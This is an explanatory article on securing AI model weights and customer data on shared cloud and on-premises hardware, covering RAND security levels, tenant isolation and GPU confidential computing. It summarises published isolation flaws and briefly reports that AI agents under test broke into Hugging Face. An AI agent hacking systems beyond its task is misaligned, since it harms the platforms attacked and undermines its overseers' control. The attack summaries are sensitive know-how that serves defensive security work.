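# Protecting AI models and algorithms while they run on shared computing platforms

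## What is protected, on whose machines, and who is involved

Protecting AI models while they run is a branch of computer security. It deals with the common case where one organisation owns a model and another owns the computers that run it. A developer may rent machines from a cloud company, license the model to a firm that sells access to it, or install it in a customer's data centre. Somebody else then administers the hardware, and strangers may be running their own programs on it. The developer wants to stop those people from copying the model, learning how it works, or changing what it computes.

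A graphics processing unit (GPU) is a chip that performs many arithmetic operations in parallel, and large models run on groups of them. Cloud companies divide physical machines among customers, called tenants. One way they do this is with virtual machines, each of which behaves like a complete computer with its own operating system. Software called a hypervisor creates several virtual machines on one physical machine and keeps them apart. A container, which packages a program with the files it needs, is lighter than a virtual machine because it normally shares the core of the operating system with the other containers on the machine.

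### The assets

A language model generates text by combining its input with its weights, the numbers produced by training, in a long series of multiplications and additions. The weights are its most valuable part, since anyone who has them and compatible software can run the model without the owner. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design guide from the security firm Pattern Labs and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, defines a model's architecture as the order and layout of its mathematical operations. A rival can apply a stolen architecture to a different model, so it is valuable even without the weights.

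The serving software loads the weights, groups incoming requests and returns answers. Its methods for running a model quickly may be trade secrets too, but many owners use open-source programs that anyone can read, so for them the concern is tampering rather than copying. System instructions are text that the owner places ahead of each user's message to steer the model's behaviour. The KV cache ("key-value" cache) stores intermediate results so that the model doesn't have to reprocess text it has already read. The cache is created only when the model runs, and it needs as much protection as customers' text because it is derived from that text.

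Prompts and answers belong to the customer, not the model's owner. But they pass through the same memory as the weights, so both kinds of secret face many of the same risks.

### How a machine serves a request

If a proprietary model has one trillion parameters, also called weights, and each takes eight bits (one byte), the weights occupy 10¹² bytes, or 1 terabyte. This size is realistic, since Pattern Labs and Anthropic put the largest models of mid-2025 at hundreds of billions to a few trillion parameters. The French developer Mistral published the weights of a one-trillion-parameter model in October 2026, and vLLM's deployment guide *Kimi K2 Instruct* covers a Chinese model with a trillion parameters in the same eight-bit form. Anyone may download those two models, so they serve here only to check the scale.

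No single GPU can hold a one-terabyte model. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, rents out a machine with eight GPUs that have 180 gigabytes of memory each, or 1,440 in total. Splitting the model evenly puts 125 gigabytes on each GPU and leaves 55 free, about 440 gigabytes in all. The same machine has 2 tebibytes of ordinary memory and 30 terabytes of local disk. It can therefore hold a complete copy of the model in GPU memory, in ordinary memory and on disk, so protecting only the GPUs leaves any copies in the other two places exposed.

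Gordic, in *Inside vLLM*, follows a request through vLLM, an open-source serving program. Applied to the trillion-parameter model, the sequence runs roughly like this:

1. The software copies the weights from storage into GPU memory, usually by way of the machine's ordinary memory.
2. It makes a trial run, measures how much GPU memory remains, and sets that aside for the KV cache in small blocks, each with room for 16 tokens. A token is a word or a fragment of one.
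3. A user's text arrives. The software converts it into tokens and puts the request in a queue.
4. A scheduler picks requests from the queue and joins them into one batch, which the GPUs process together.
5. In the first pass over a request, called prefill, the model reads the whole prompt, fills the KV cache and produces one token.
6. Each further pass, called decode, adds one more token.
7. The software turns the tokens back into text, sends it to the user and returns the cache blocks to the common pool.

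Several of these steps matter for security. Batching places different customers' text in a single computation, where position markers and masks keep each request from using the others' text. This separation depends entirely on correct software, since there is no physical barrier between the requests. Returning a cache block to the pool does not erase it. By default, vLLM keeps the old contents until it needs the space, so that a later request with the same opening can reuse them. Decoding requires the GPUs to read the weights again for every pass, so the weights must stay accessible between passes.

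The cache can hold a lot of other people's text. For a conventional design, Gordic gives the size of a 16-token block in each layer of the model as 2 × 16 × the number of key-value heads × the size of each head × the bytes per number. Suppose the model has 64 layers and eight heads of 128 numbers, at two bytes per number. One block then needs 65,536 bytes per layer, or about 4.2 megabytes over all layers. The 440 gigabytes left over would hold about 105,000 blocks, or 1.7 million tokens. That is enough for more than 160 conversations of 10,000 tokens each in one machine's memory. Real designs vary, and the software needs some of the space for other work, but the order of magnitude is right.

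### Where encryption stops

Companies have long encrypted files on disk and traffic on the network. Kerner (2026), in *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference*, points out that this protection ends when a model processes a prompt, because the prompt is then in memory as plain text. The model's weights are also unencrypted in memory at that point. Matrix multiplication, which takes up most of a model's running time, needs the actual values of the inputs and weights and produces unencrypted outputs. Homomorphic encryption allows computation on encrypted numbers, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic judged it in 2025 to be too immature for the scale and speed that AI services require.

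| Asset | Before the model runs | Unencrypted while the model runs |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | On disk or in cloud storage, where the owner can encrypt them | In ordinary memory during loading; in GPU memory for as long as the service is up |
| Architecture | In configuration files and code beside the weights | In ordinary memory, and in the sequence of operations on the GPUs |
| Serving software | In a disk or container image, often unencrypted | In ordinary memory, with some parts on the GPUs |
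| System instructions | In the service's settings | In ordinary memory as text; in GPU memory as tokens and cache entries |
| KV cache | Does not yet exist | In GPU memory, and on the internal network if machines exchange it |
| Prompts and answers | With the customer; encrypted on the way in | In ordinary memory and GPU memory |

In a multi-machine vLLM installation, all traffic between the machines is insecure by default, including transfers of the KV cache, though many people assume that encryption already covers it. vLLM's *Security* documentation warns of this and tells administrators to put those machines on an isolated network. The eight-GPU example avoids the problem because it fits in one machine, but a busier service would need more than one.

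NVIDIA's *Confidential Computing for AI* calls the time data spends decrypted an "exposure window". This window may be brief for a single prompt, but for the weights it lasts as long as the service runs, which could be months. During that time, an ordinary machine's operating system and hypervisor can read the memory, and so can whoever controls them. Trusted execution environments are meant to prevent this. They are parts of a processor whose memory the hardware shields from the machine's other software.

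### What can go wrong

Security engineers sort failures into those of confidentiality, integrity and availability. Confidentiality means that only authorised people can read something, integrity means that nobody can alter it without authority, and availability means that it works when its users need it. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in July 2026 as SP 800-239, gives an example of each. In the confidentiality example, a GPU's memory is not properly cleared after a job, so the next tenant can read what the last one left behind. For integrity, the draft cites research in which attackers disturbed a GPU's memory chips until stored values changed and the model's accuracy fell sharply. For availability, it describes attackers who flood a service with inputs that take unusually long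 to compute.

A breach of integrity can lead to a breach of confidentiality. For example, someone who alters the serving software can make it send out the weights. Measures that serve one goal can also work against another. Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest that owners of especially risky models keep the system that holds the decryption key offline except when the weights need decrypting. This makes theft less likely, but a machine that restarts unexpectedly may have to wait for its key.

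### The parties and the trust dilemma

Guo and Tomlinson describe a three-way "Trust Dilemma" among model owners, the users who supply data, and the operators of the data centre. They take the idea from NVIDIA, which sells the protective hardware it recommends, but the description of who has reason to distrust whom does not depend on that hardware.

The model owner fears the platform operator, who administers the physical machines. Servers normally have a small separate processor, the baseboard management controller, that lets administrators restart the machine, replace its low-level software and change how it starts up without going through the operating system. NVIDIA stresses the danger that an administrator will inspect or steal the model, while Guo and Tomlinson discuss sabotage of weights and algorithms, and an owner has to plan for both. Even if the operator is honest as a company,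 the threat can come from one employee or contractor with the right access, or from an outsider who has taken over that person's account.

The data owner is the customer whose text goes into the model. The operator might read this data in memory, and the model's owner might keep or misuse it. *Formally Verified ZDR AI Inference* (Kang, 2026) describes a case involving "zero data retention", a promise many providers make not to store customers' requests. In November 2026, the security firm Dragos reported evidence of privacy failures at several providers, some involving requests that customers had marked for zero retention. OpenRouter, which passes requests on to many providers, then removed 125 model endpoints from its list of those eligible for such requests. The case concerns prompts rather than weights, but a model owner whose only safeguard is a contract faces a similar risk.

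The platform operator worries that its tenants might run malicious code or try to gain control of the underlying machine. In Pattern Labs and Anthropic's account, the operator instead wants to assure the other two parties that it cannot see their secrets. A cloud company has reason to want both, but the two goals conflict because the less an operator can see of a tenant's work, the harder it is to tell whether that work is hostile.

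An attack may also come from a co-tenant, a stranger whose programs run on the same hardware. Guo and Tomlinson note that operators may divide even a single GPU among tenants to keep it busy. They warn of leaks between tenants and of breakouts, in which an attacker escapes from a container or virtual machine to reach the host or other tenants' memory. Another possible attacker is someone with physical access: a technician, a thief, or a person who handles the equipment before delivery. They can attempt things that no remote attacker can, such as chilling memory chips so that they keep their contents after the power goes off, or adding a component to the circuit board. Attackers' skill and funding matter as much as their access, and RAND, a research institute, uses skill and funding to grade protection in five security levels.

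### Three settings

The same terabyte of weights is exposed to different people depending on where it runs. In the simplest arrangement, the model owner rents machines and builds its own service on them. The model owner controls the serving software and settings, and the cloud company controls everything underneath. If the model owner rents the whole eight-GPU machine, no other tenant shares its GPUs, but others may still share the storage and network. The data owner sees only the finished service and must trust both the model owner and the cloud company.

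An owner that uses a third-party inference provider, such as Amazon Bedrock or Google's Vertex AI, also gives up control of the serving software. The provider receives the requests, runs the model and sends back the answers, so a logging mistake or a faulty update on its side can expose both the owner's model and the customer's data. Unless encryption keeps the weights hidden from the provider itself, the owner has to rely on the provider's staff and procedures much as it relies on its own.

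The third arrangement puts a proprietary model on the customer's premises. Demand comes from organisations, such as hospitals, banks and government bodies, that are not allowed to send sensitive records outside. NVIDIA has announced that such customers can run Google's Gemini models in their own data centres through Google Distributed Cloud, which can also work without an outside connection. Business Quarter's *AWS expands on-premises enterprise AI capabilities* (2026) reports that in December 2026 AWS extended a similar offer to models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

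When a model runs on the customer's premises, the data owner has the least to worry about and the model owner the most. The customer supplies the data, controls the building and, in some installations, administers the machines. It therefore has unlimited time to attack the model, with nobody from the developer present. Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure* describes what each side wants. The customer wants to keep its records on machines that it runs, while the developer wants the weights to be usable only by a serving program that it has approved. Both demands are reasonable, and a licence agreement can record them, but it cannot stop an administrator from copying the weights out of memory.

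## Choosing the adversary and how far to share the hardware

No owner can defend a model equally well against a hobbyist, a cloud technician and a foreign intelligence service. The measures that might stop an intelligence service would make most commercial products unusable, so the owner has to decide whom to stop before buying any protection. The owner first lists the assets, then names the strongest attacker to stop, and only then chooses how much hardware to share with other customers. A company that starts with the cheapest hosting has to accept the other customers and administrators that come with it, and learns only afterwards which attackers it can still resist.

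The list of assets should record whether copying, alteration or an outage would do the most harm in each case. Alteration would do the most harm for open-source serving software, while copying is usually worst for proprietary weights because the owner can never get a stolen copy back.

### Five grades of attacker

*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) defines the best-known scale, drawing on interviews with 32 specialists from AI companies, the security industry and government. The scale has five grades of attacker, called operational capacities (OC1 to OC5). Each grade describes the people, time and money behind a single operation, so the same country can run a routine operation at OC4 and a top-priority one at OC5. Each grade has a matching security level (SL1 to SL5), which includes all the measures of the levels below it.

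| Grade and level | People and time | Budget | Typical attackers | Some measures the level adds for weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1, SL1 | One person with limited expertise, several days | $1,000 | Hobbyists, untargeted attacks | Access control, multifactor authentication, encryption where practical |
| OC2, SL2 | One capable professional, several weeks | $10,000 | Individual professional hackers | Weights only on servers, keys in a key management system, outside security reviews |
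| OC3, SL3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months; or an insider | $1 million | Criminal groups, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Interfaces that make copying hard, approval by several people, two independent layers of security |
| OC4, SL4 | 100 specialists, one year | $10 million | Standard operations of leading state-sponsored groups | Confidential computing, hardware limits on output rate, four independent layers |
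| OC5, SL5 | 1,000 specialists, several years | $1 billion | Top-priority operations of the most capable states | A completely isolated network, eight independent layers |

OC3 covers both criminal groups and insiders. An insider has far less money and skill than a criminal group but already has access. RAND puts them together because a solid defence against either takes a similar investment. When an owner rents machines, the insiders include the cloud company's administrators as well as the owner's own staff.

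RAND lists 38 attack vectors, or ways of getting at the weights, in nine categories. Many require no clever code, such as stolen passwords, forgotten extra copies of the weights, bribery, tampered equipment and armed break-ins. A thief needs only one route, so spending heavily against one category does not make up for a gap in another. Eight of the 38 looked infeasible for attackers up to OC3 but feasible for OC4 or OC5, so a company used to ordinary crime may never have thought about them.

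The lower levels are more reliable than the higher ones. RAND's experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 and argued over details at SL3. Above that, some thought SL3 was already enough to stop anyone, while others doubted that any system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. The feasibility scores estimate the chance that a single operation succeeds against an average technology company with basic security, so a famous model that attracts many attempts is at greater risk than the scores suggest.

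RAND placed confidential computing, which runs work inside trusted execution environments, at SL4. Its experts overwhelmingly agreed that this was the right next step for protecting weights, but in mid-2024 RAND judged the technology not yet ready for production. It also considered SL5 unachievable at the time.

### Why ideas are harder to contain than weights

The 2024 scale covers only weights. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, July 2026) extends it to the techniques and design know-how behind a model. Its list, compiled after a workshop with 20 experts, has 44 attack vectors in the same nine categories. Six are new: drawing secrets out of people in conversation, learning them from former employees, looking over someone's shoulder, surveillance from outside a building, surveillance from inside it, and poisoning training data so that a model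 later gives secrets away.

Size explains much of the difference. The weights in the running example fill a terabyte. A few lines of pseudocode describing a valuable technique might fill two kilobytes, one 500-millionth of the size, and a person can memorise them. An owner can also keep weights on a handful of servers, whereas a technique is recorded in source code, documents and chat messages, and known to everyone who works with it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found no strong link between how valuable an idea is and how easy it is to defend. Their example is the attention mechanism that modern language models use, which a researcher could have given away in a phone call.

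A running system exposes only some of these ideas. It most exposes the methods that make a model fast or cheap to serve, such as quantisation, which stores weights in fewer bits, and routing, which sends each token through only part of the model. It also exposes the architecture, which the serving software needs to run the model. Training recipes and methods for cleaning data don't need to be on the machine, although stolen weights can reveal some of the techniques that produced them. Outsiders can also infer part of an architecture from a model's answers and response times, without breaking in.

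Locking down the server protects one copy of an idea but leaves the copies on laptops and in people's memories unprotected. To protect those, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues rely mainly on compartmentalisation, dividing knowledge so that few people or machines hold all of it. At level 2, this is an informal need-to-know habit. Level 3 adds formal compartments with their own access lists. At level 4, encryption separates the compartments, which share as few resources as possible. The machines that handle sensitive techniques also have no connection to outside networks. At level 5, nobody may work in more than one of the top compartments.

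A company may aim for different levels, such as level 4 for its weights and level 2 for its insights. It has less freedom to set the higher level for its insights, because the insight levels build on the weight levels. For example, a company whose main secret is an unusually fast serving engine still has to protect the model that runs on it.

### The SL5 draft and the law

In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) begin to turn RAND's top level into requirements engineers can follow. Their non-profit task force includes engineers from leading AI companies and government security specialists. It wants AI companies, by 2028 or 2029, to be able to reach SL5 within six months of deciding to. This first draft (version 0.1) therefore concentrates on buildings, chips, suppliers and staff vetting, which take years to prepare.

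The draft places all sensitive work on a network with no outside connection. Software can access the weights directly only in "Weight Enclaves" inside that network. Each enclave sits in a single building and runs only code that has been tested and cryptographically signed, so nobody can try out programs there interactively. A physical limit on outgoing bandwidth is meant to keep the weights in even if other defences fail, and larger transfers must go on encrypted disks. Two authorised people must be present in the equipment rooms at all times.

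These rules cover development, training and a company's internal use of its models, but not a service that the public can reach. The draft's account of what current chips lack is still useful to any owner. NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs, for example, depend on a trusted execution environment in the server's main processor to isolate their memory and check their code. Chipmakers also exclude physical attacks from the threats they promise to resist, and no current product stops an attacker from combining several permitted operations into one that leaks data. Thiergart and colleagues say they don't know whether private companies can vet staff well enough without government help, or whether anyone can secure a long-distance link against a capable state.

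The law requires much less. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers of the most advanced models to publish a framework that includes how they secure unreleased weights against unauthorised transfer or modification. New York's RAISE Act will require a similar framework from 1 January 2027 and give developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but signing it is one way to show compliance with the EU's AI Act. Signatories that develop the models with the greatest potential for harm must state which attackers they intend their security to stop, including outside criminals and insiders, and adopt measures to match. Of the three, the EU code comes closest to requiring the choice of adversary that RAND's grades are designed to support.

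### Five degrees of sharing

Once the owner has chosen which attacker to defend against, it can decide which other customers to share hardware with. The fewer it accepts, the more idle time it pays for. An owner that rents a machine around the clock but uses it a quarter of the time pays four times the listed price for each useful hour. The main arrangements compare as follows, from most to least shared.

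| Arrangement | What separates tenants | Capacity left idle | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time-slicing one GPU | Driver software that switches between programs; no memory reserved for each | Very little | One tenant's crash or demand for memory can stop the others; flaws in the driver |
| Hardware partitions of one GPU | Circuits that reserve memory, cache and processing units for each tenant | The unused part of each fixed partition | Flaws in the driver; leaks through the parts that tenants still share |
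| Whole GPU | The hypervisor if tenants use virtual machines; only the shared operating system if they use containers | Whatever the tenant's model doesn't fill | Escape to the host; data left in memory for the next tenant |
| Whole server | Separate processors and memory; often a shared network and storage | Quiet hours | Dishonest administrators; tampered low-level software; attacks over the network |
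| Dedicated facility | Walls, guards and a separate network | Quiet hours and spare machines | Insiders, compromised suppliers, physical intrusion |

With time-slicing, a GPU works for one tenant for a short interval and then switches to another. This suits a company's own teams, who mostly want to avoid waste and have little reason to attack each other. It is a poor choice for unrelated tenants because they share memory chips and caches, which makes possible timing leaks and Rowhammer, a method of flipping bits in another tenant's memory.

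NVIDIA's Multi-Instance GPU (MIG) feature splits one GPU in hardware into as many as seven partitions, each with its own share of memory and processing units. MIG divides the memory into eight shares but allows only seven partitions, so splitting a 180-gigabyte GPU equally among seven tenants gives each about 22.5 gigabytes and leaves another 22.5 unused. A tenant with a 10-gigabyte model also leaves more than half of its partition's memory unused. MIG separates tenants much more firmly than time-slicing does, but they all still depend on the same driver and physical chip.

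Renting a whole GPU keeps other tenants off that chip, but they may be using the one beside it. Their separation then depends largely on software. A hypervisor offers each virtual machine a fairly narrow set of functions, while the operating system that containers share gives an attacker many more places to find a flaw. Renting a whole server removes this risk because nobody else's programs run on it. The operator still controls the firmware and the management processor, and must make sure the previous customer left nothing behind in either.

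A dedicated facility can exclude the ordinary cloud operator too, but it has to be built for peak demand and takes years to construct. It also concentrates a great deal of value in one place. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) includes capable states and sophisticated insiders in the threat model for data centres that train the most advanced models, because these facilities hold so much investment and secret material.

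The more an owner shares hardware, the more easily an attacker can rent space nearby. Feldman (2026), in *The Global Data Center Boom Is a Gift to Spies*, warns that a Chinese company can rent the server next door instead of hacking Silicon Valley. To read a neighbour's memory, though, the attacker also needs a flaw in whatever separates the two.

### What isolation failures have exposed

Researchers keep finding such flaws. *NVIDIAScape*, a July 2025 report from the cloud-security company Wiz, describes one in the NVIDIA Container Toolkit, which gives containers access to GPUs. When a container starts, the toolkit runs a helper program on the host with full administrator rights. The helper accepted settings from the container, so a customer could supply a malicious container that made the helper run the customer's code. That customer could then read, steal or change the data and models of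 everyone else on the machine.

NVIDIA fixed the flaw, CVE-2025-23266, in version 1.17.8 of the toolkit. In the flaw's public record, the CVE Program's *CVE-2025-23266* (2025), the US cybersecurity agency CISA listed no known exploitation that July but rated the technical impact as total. The Hacker News (2025) describes two earlier flaws in the toolkit, CVE-2024-0132 and a bypass of its fix, CVE-2025-23359, that could also have given an attacker control of the whole host. Wiz concludes that containers are not a strong security barrier and that shared platforms need at least one stronger barrier, such as virtual machines. Wiz sells security products, but three such flaws in one component are good evidence for its advice.

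An attacker can also get in through a model file. In 2024, researchers at Wiz uploaded a malicious model to Hugging Face, a platform where people publish and run models. The file was in pickle, a Python format that can execute code when a program loads it. Their code ran on Hugging Face's machines, where a common configuration mistake allowed them to assume the identity of the host server. They used that identity to obtain credentials that could have given them access to other customers' private models. They also found that they could overwrite other customers' application images in a shared store. Hugging Face reports that it has resolved all related issues. Wiz found similar weaknesses at Replicate, another service that runs customers' models, where it could access sensitive customer data.

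In 2025, the developers of vLLM, which is software for serving models, fixed another flaw involving pickle, CVE-2025-32444. The flaw was in an optional component that moves the KV cache between machines. The component accepted pickle data over unprotected network connections, so anyone who could reach those connections could run code on the server. The single-machine setup in the running example does not need this component.

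A flaw in Google's Vertex AI shows that even exclusive hardware may not help if the model is intercepted on its way there. *Pickle in the Middle*, from Palo Alto Networks' security research group Unit 42, explains that when a customer did not specify a storage location for uploads, Google's Python tools built its name from the customer's project name and region, without checking who owned the location. An attacker could therefore create the location first and receive the customer's model. In the researchers' test, the attacker had about 2.5 seconds to replace the model before Google's service read the file, and an automated program did so in less than 1.5 seconds.

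The replacement model ran the attacker's code when the victim deployed it, and that code sent out a credential with broad permissions. In their own test environment, the researchers used the credential to read models from other deployments in the same Google-managed project, including one with complete trained weights. They did not show that it gave access to an unrelated customer's project. Google released a first fix on 31 March 2026 and the final one on 15 April. The attacker would also have received the victim's original file, so owners can get some protection against both the theft and the swap by encrypting the weights before upload and checking a signature before loading them.

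Unit 42 used a language model to search Google's code and says analysis that once took days now goes much faster. In July 2026, agents built by OpenAI broke into Hugging Face while being tested on their hacking skills. RAND grades operations by the people, weeks and dollars they take, so as AI does more of the work, a small group can mount an operation that used to need a larger group. An owner who plans for OC2 today should expect attackers with OC2 budgets to do some of what RAND assigned to OC3.

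### RAND's isolated data centre

RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (4 August 2026) describes an SL5 facility, designed to protect against the strongest attackers, that only runs trained models. The system is divided into strictly separate parts connected by data diodes, which let data pass in only one direction. Designers use mathematical proof (formal methods) to check the most critical components and the rules for passing data between the parts. RAND says that such a facility can be built today with proven technology.

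This is a large change from 2024, when RAND thought SL5 out of reach, but the two judgements are about different systems. In 2024, RAND doubted that anyone could defend an internet-connected system against a determined state with off-the-shelf products. The new design limits connections, keeps the software fixed and lets few people in, which gives up most of the convenience of such a system. RAND accepts that these constraints rule out many uses and recommends the design for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. It also calls for detailed design work and prototypes, so its confidence is based on proven parts, not yet on a working building.

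In their March presentation *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers*, Comer and Young (2026) made similar choices for a data centre that has to withstand a state attacker. They started from a generic design and cut every step and feature they could, ending with a service that runs intermittently, tolerates delay, has fixed software and no networking, and needs very few people on site. An analyst who can wait for an answer might accept that, but it could not work for a customer-service chatbot or a model whose developer updates it every week.

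### The choice for the one-terabyte model

The owner of the one-terabyte model wants to protect the model's weights, its customers' text and any serving software it has written. If the model is a commercial product with no unusually dangerous abilities, it is reasonable to plan for an OC3 attacker, which means a criminal group with a million dollars to spend or an insider at the owner or the cloud company.

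The owner should rent the whole server, largely because the model leaves little GPU memory to share. The weights fill more than two-thirds of each GPU's memory, and the KV cache needs most of the rest. Sharing that memory with another tenant would save some money but leave less room for the owner's own customers. The extra cost of isolation is mainly that of paying for the server when demand is low. The owner can still use containers to package software, but should not rely on them for isolation. It should also encrypt and sign the weights before they leave its own systems, and install security updates promptly.

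The same server would not be enough against OC4. RAND's SL4 includes four independent layers of security, hardware that limits how fast data can leave, and a ban on other devices near the machine. A tenant can't put these measures in place in someone else's building, so it would need a dedicated facility or a cloud company willing to provide one. Against OC5, the owner would have to give up the public service and run the model in something like RAND's isolated data centre.

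Renting the whole server keeps other customers' programs off the machine, but an administrator at the cloud company can still read the memory. RAND counts insiders as OC3 attackers, so an owner on rented hardware needs confidential computing at SL3, even though RAND introduced it only at SL4.

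## Running the model in encrypted, isolated memory

Confidential computing prevents the hypervisor from reading or changing a tenant's memory. The model still runs on the operator's machine, but inside trusted execution environments (TEEs), one in the main processor (CPU) and one in each GPU, with encrypted connections between them.

### The confidential virtual machine

The TEEs that matter most for AI protect a whole virtual machine, called a confidential virtual machine. Intel's version is Trust Domain Extensions (TDX), and AMD's is Secure Encrypted Virtualization (SEV), whose current form is SEV-SNP. Ordinary programs run unchanged on the guest operating system, which is the one inside the virtual machine.

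*Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025) describes how the processor encrypts each confidential virtual machine's memory with a different temporary key. An encryption engine in the memory controller encrypts data on its way to the memory chips and decrypts it on the way back, so the model's weights are unencrypted only inside the processor. The hypervisor and the host's operating system never hold the key, so an administrator who dumps the memory gets only ciphertext.

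Encryption alone does not stop tampering. Without knowing the key, an attacker could still overwrite ciphertext with junk, make one of the virtual machine's addresses point to the wrong page of memory, or put back an old copy of a page. The last of these, called replay, might restore a login permission that the owner has since withdrawn. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) lists all three as tampering that the hardware detects. That claim is reasonable for attempts by the hypervisor, but TEE.fail and related attacks have shown that it overstates the protection against an attacker with equipment on the memory bus. Protection also varies by product. The NVIDIA white paper *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) recommends SEV-SNP over plain SEV because SEV-SNP protects against attacks on memory integrity.

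The hypervisor still starts the virtual machine, decides when it runs, assigns its GPUs and carries its network and disk traffic. It can also pause the virtual machine or shut it down, and it can see how much data goes in and out. Network cards and disks cannot access the private memory, so the virtual machine has to share some pages with the host. The host can read any unencrypted data the guest software puts in those pages.

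### Extending the protection to the GPU

NVIDIA's confidential mode for GPUs requires a confidential virtual machine on an Intel or AMD processor. When a GPU starts in this mode, it sets aside part of its memory, called the compute protected region. A hardware firewall stops the host from reaching this region over PCIe, the connection between the CPU and the GPU. Once one of the GPU's computing units has used the region, that unit cannot access memory outside the region, and any attempt causes a fault. Data enters and leaves the region through other units that can encrypt, decrypt or check it.

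Gu and colleagues at IBM Research and Ohio State University tested part of the firewall on an H100. They tried to read the whole 16-megabyte window through which the host normally reaches the GPU's control registers. In confidential mode, 99.78% of the reads returned zero, but 1,042 locations returned other values. NVIDIA has not published what most of these registers do, so the researchers could not tell whether any was dangerous. They asked NVIDIA to explain why each has to stay accessible.

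The CPU and GPU need shared keys to exchange data. NVIDIA's driver, running inside the confidential virtual machine, and the GPU's firmware agree on a secret through a Diffie–Hellman exchange, a method that works even if others are listening. They derive separate keys from it for different purposes and directions. The H100 has 44 of these keys, 32 of which protect the engines that copy data in and out.

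The copy engines use AES-GCM, a standard cipher that also attaches a tag to each message. If someone changes the message, the tag no longer matches and the receiver rejects it. Each message uses a new number from a counter, and each side keeps its own copy of that counter. If an attacker resends an old message, the receiver rejects it because its counter has already advanced.

These keys can stay in use for a long time on a service that runs for months. In its August 2025 release notes, NVIDIA (2025) warned that its eight-GPU mode for the older Hopper generation could not replace them while running. An attacker with full control of the host could collect ciphertext and try to break the cipher or the key. The remedy was to shut down and relaunch the confidential virtual machine.

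Data moves between the CPU and GPU through staging buffers, which NVIDIA calls bounce buffers. The host can also read these areas of shared memory, so the sender encrypts the data before putting it there, and the receiver decrypts it after taking it out.

Gu and colleagues found that the H100 encrypted the driver's commands to the GPU but left most of the bookkeeping data beside them unencrypted. An attacker on the host could read this data to follow the status of the commands, and might be able to change it to make the GPU skip, repeat or reorder them. The researchers reported this to NVIDIA and recommended encrypting the bookkeeping data too. They could not assess the path that ordinary GPU programs use, because much of NVIDIA's software for it is closed-source.

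### Following one block of weights

Take a block of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, which is about 16.8 megabytes at one byte per weight. On a server with Blackwell GPUs, the generation after Hopper, its journey looks like this:

1. The block starts on disk or in cloud storage as ciphertext, because the owner encrypted it before uploading it. In the design described in Red Hat's *Enhancing AI inference security with confidential computing* (2025), the weights travel in an encrypted and signed container image. The operator can copy the file but cannot read it.
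2. The host delivers the ciphertext to a shared page, and the guest software copies it into private memory. The operator learns the size and timing of the transfer.
3. The owner checks the machine through attestation, a signed report of what it is running, and then releases the key. The guest software decrypts the block. It is now plaintext to the guest operating system, the serving software and anyone with enough rights inside the virtual machine. The host still sees only ciphertext in the memory chips.
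4. NVIDIA's driver encrypts the block with a session key and places it in a staging buffer, where the host can see it but not read it.
5. The GPU fetches the block over PCIe, checks its tag and decrypts it into the protected region. The block is now plaintext in GPU memory. The GPU's firmware and the programs that the guest runs there can reach it, while the firewall keeps the host out.
6. The GPU reads the block again for each pass through the model and multiplies it by the incoming values, all in plaintext. If other GPUs need the results, these travel over NVLink, NVIDIA's fast connection between GPUs, which is encrypted on Blackwell.
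7. The block itself normally stays on the GPU, and only the model's output returns. The GPU encrypts the output and puts it in a staging buffer. The guest software decrypts it, turns it into text and encrypts it again for the user. If the software needs to move the weights out of the GPU, they take the same route back.

At shutdown, the GPU deletes its session keys and wipes the memory before anything outside can read it. Until then, the host never handles the block in plaintext, but software inside the virtual machine can read it from step 3 onwards. The owner should therefore delete the copy in ordinary memory after loading, or it could remain there for as long as the service runs.

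### Where GPU memory is encrypted and where it isn't

According to Gu and colleagues, data must be in plaintext in the H100's memory for the GPU to work on it, and the firewall keeps outsiders from reaching it. *The Serialized Bridge* (Yin and Wang, 2026) describes the same arrangement for the B300, a Blackwell GPU. Secondary sources often get this wrong. The cloud provider Spheron, for example, says the H100 encrypts everything it writes to its memory.

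NVIDIA's documents could be clearer about memory encryption. Nertney and Mandakolathur mention keys that encrypt "the virtual machine and GPU memories", which could easily suggest that both are encrypted in the same way. The release notes are more specific. They mention encryption between the GPU and memory chips for only one product, the RTX PRO 6000, whose memory is outside the GPU's package, and not for the H100 or B200.

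The different treatment makes sense given where the memory is. The H100 and B200 have their memory chips in the same sealed package as the processor, where it is hard to attach a probe without destroying something. The RTX PRO 6000's memory chips are easier to reach, so NVIDIA encrypts the traffic to them.

In the running example, the weights in GPU memory therefore depend on an access barrier for protection. If a hardware or firmware flaw broke the barrier, the attacker would get usable weights. The same failure in the CPU's memory would still leave a layer of encryption.

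### Hopper, Blackwell and Rubin

NVIDIA introduced confidential computing with the Hopper generation in 2023. The basic mode gives each confidential virtual machine one GPU. A later mode, Protected PCIe, puts eight GPUs and their four NVLink switches into a single confidential virtual machine, but leaves the traffic between the GPUs unencrypted. Eight H200 GPUs have 1,128 gigabytes of memory in total (141 each), so they could barely hold the one-terabyte model. The unencrypted traffic would then include intermediate results derived from customers' text. Other tenants could not see these results, because one virtual machine has all the GPUs, but someone who tapped the links might.

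Blackwell encrypts NVLink traffic. In August 2025, a white paper by Nertney and Mandakolathur described confidential virtual machines with up to eight Blackwell GPUs, but that month's release notes still limited each virtual machine to one GPU. An owner who relied on the white paper would have found that the one-terabyte model could not run confidentially on the B200 server. By 2026, NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* listed support for up to eight GPUs on both the B200 and B300. It also reported tests on B300s with a model of 397 billion parameters at eight bits each. That model needs about 397 gigabytes of memory, and a B300 has 288, so the tests must have used more than one GPU.

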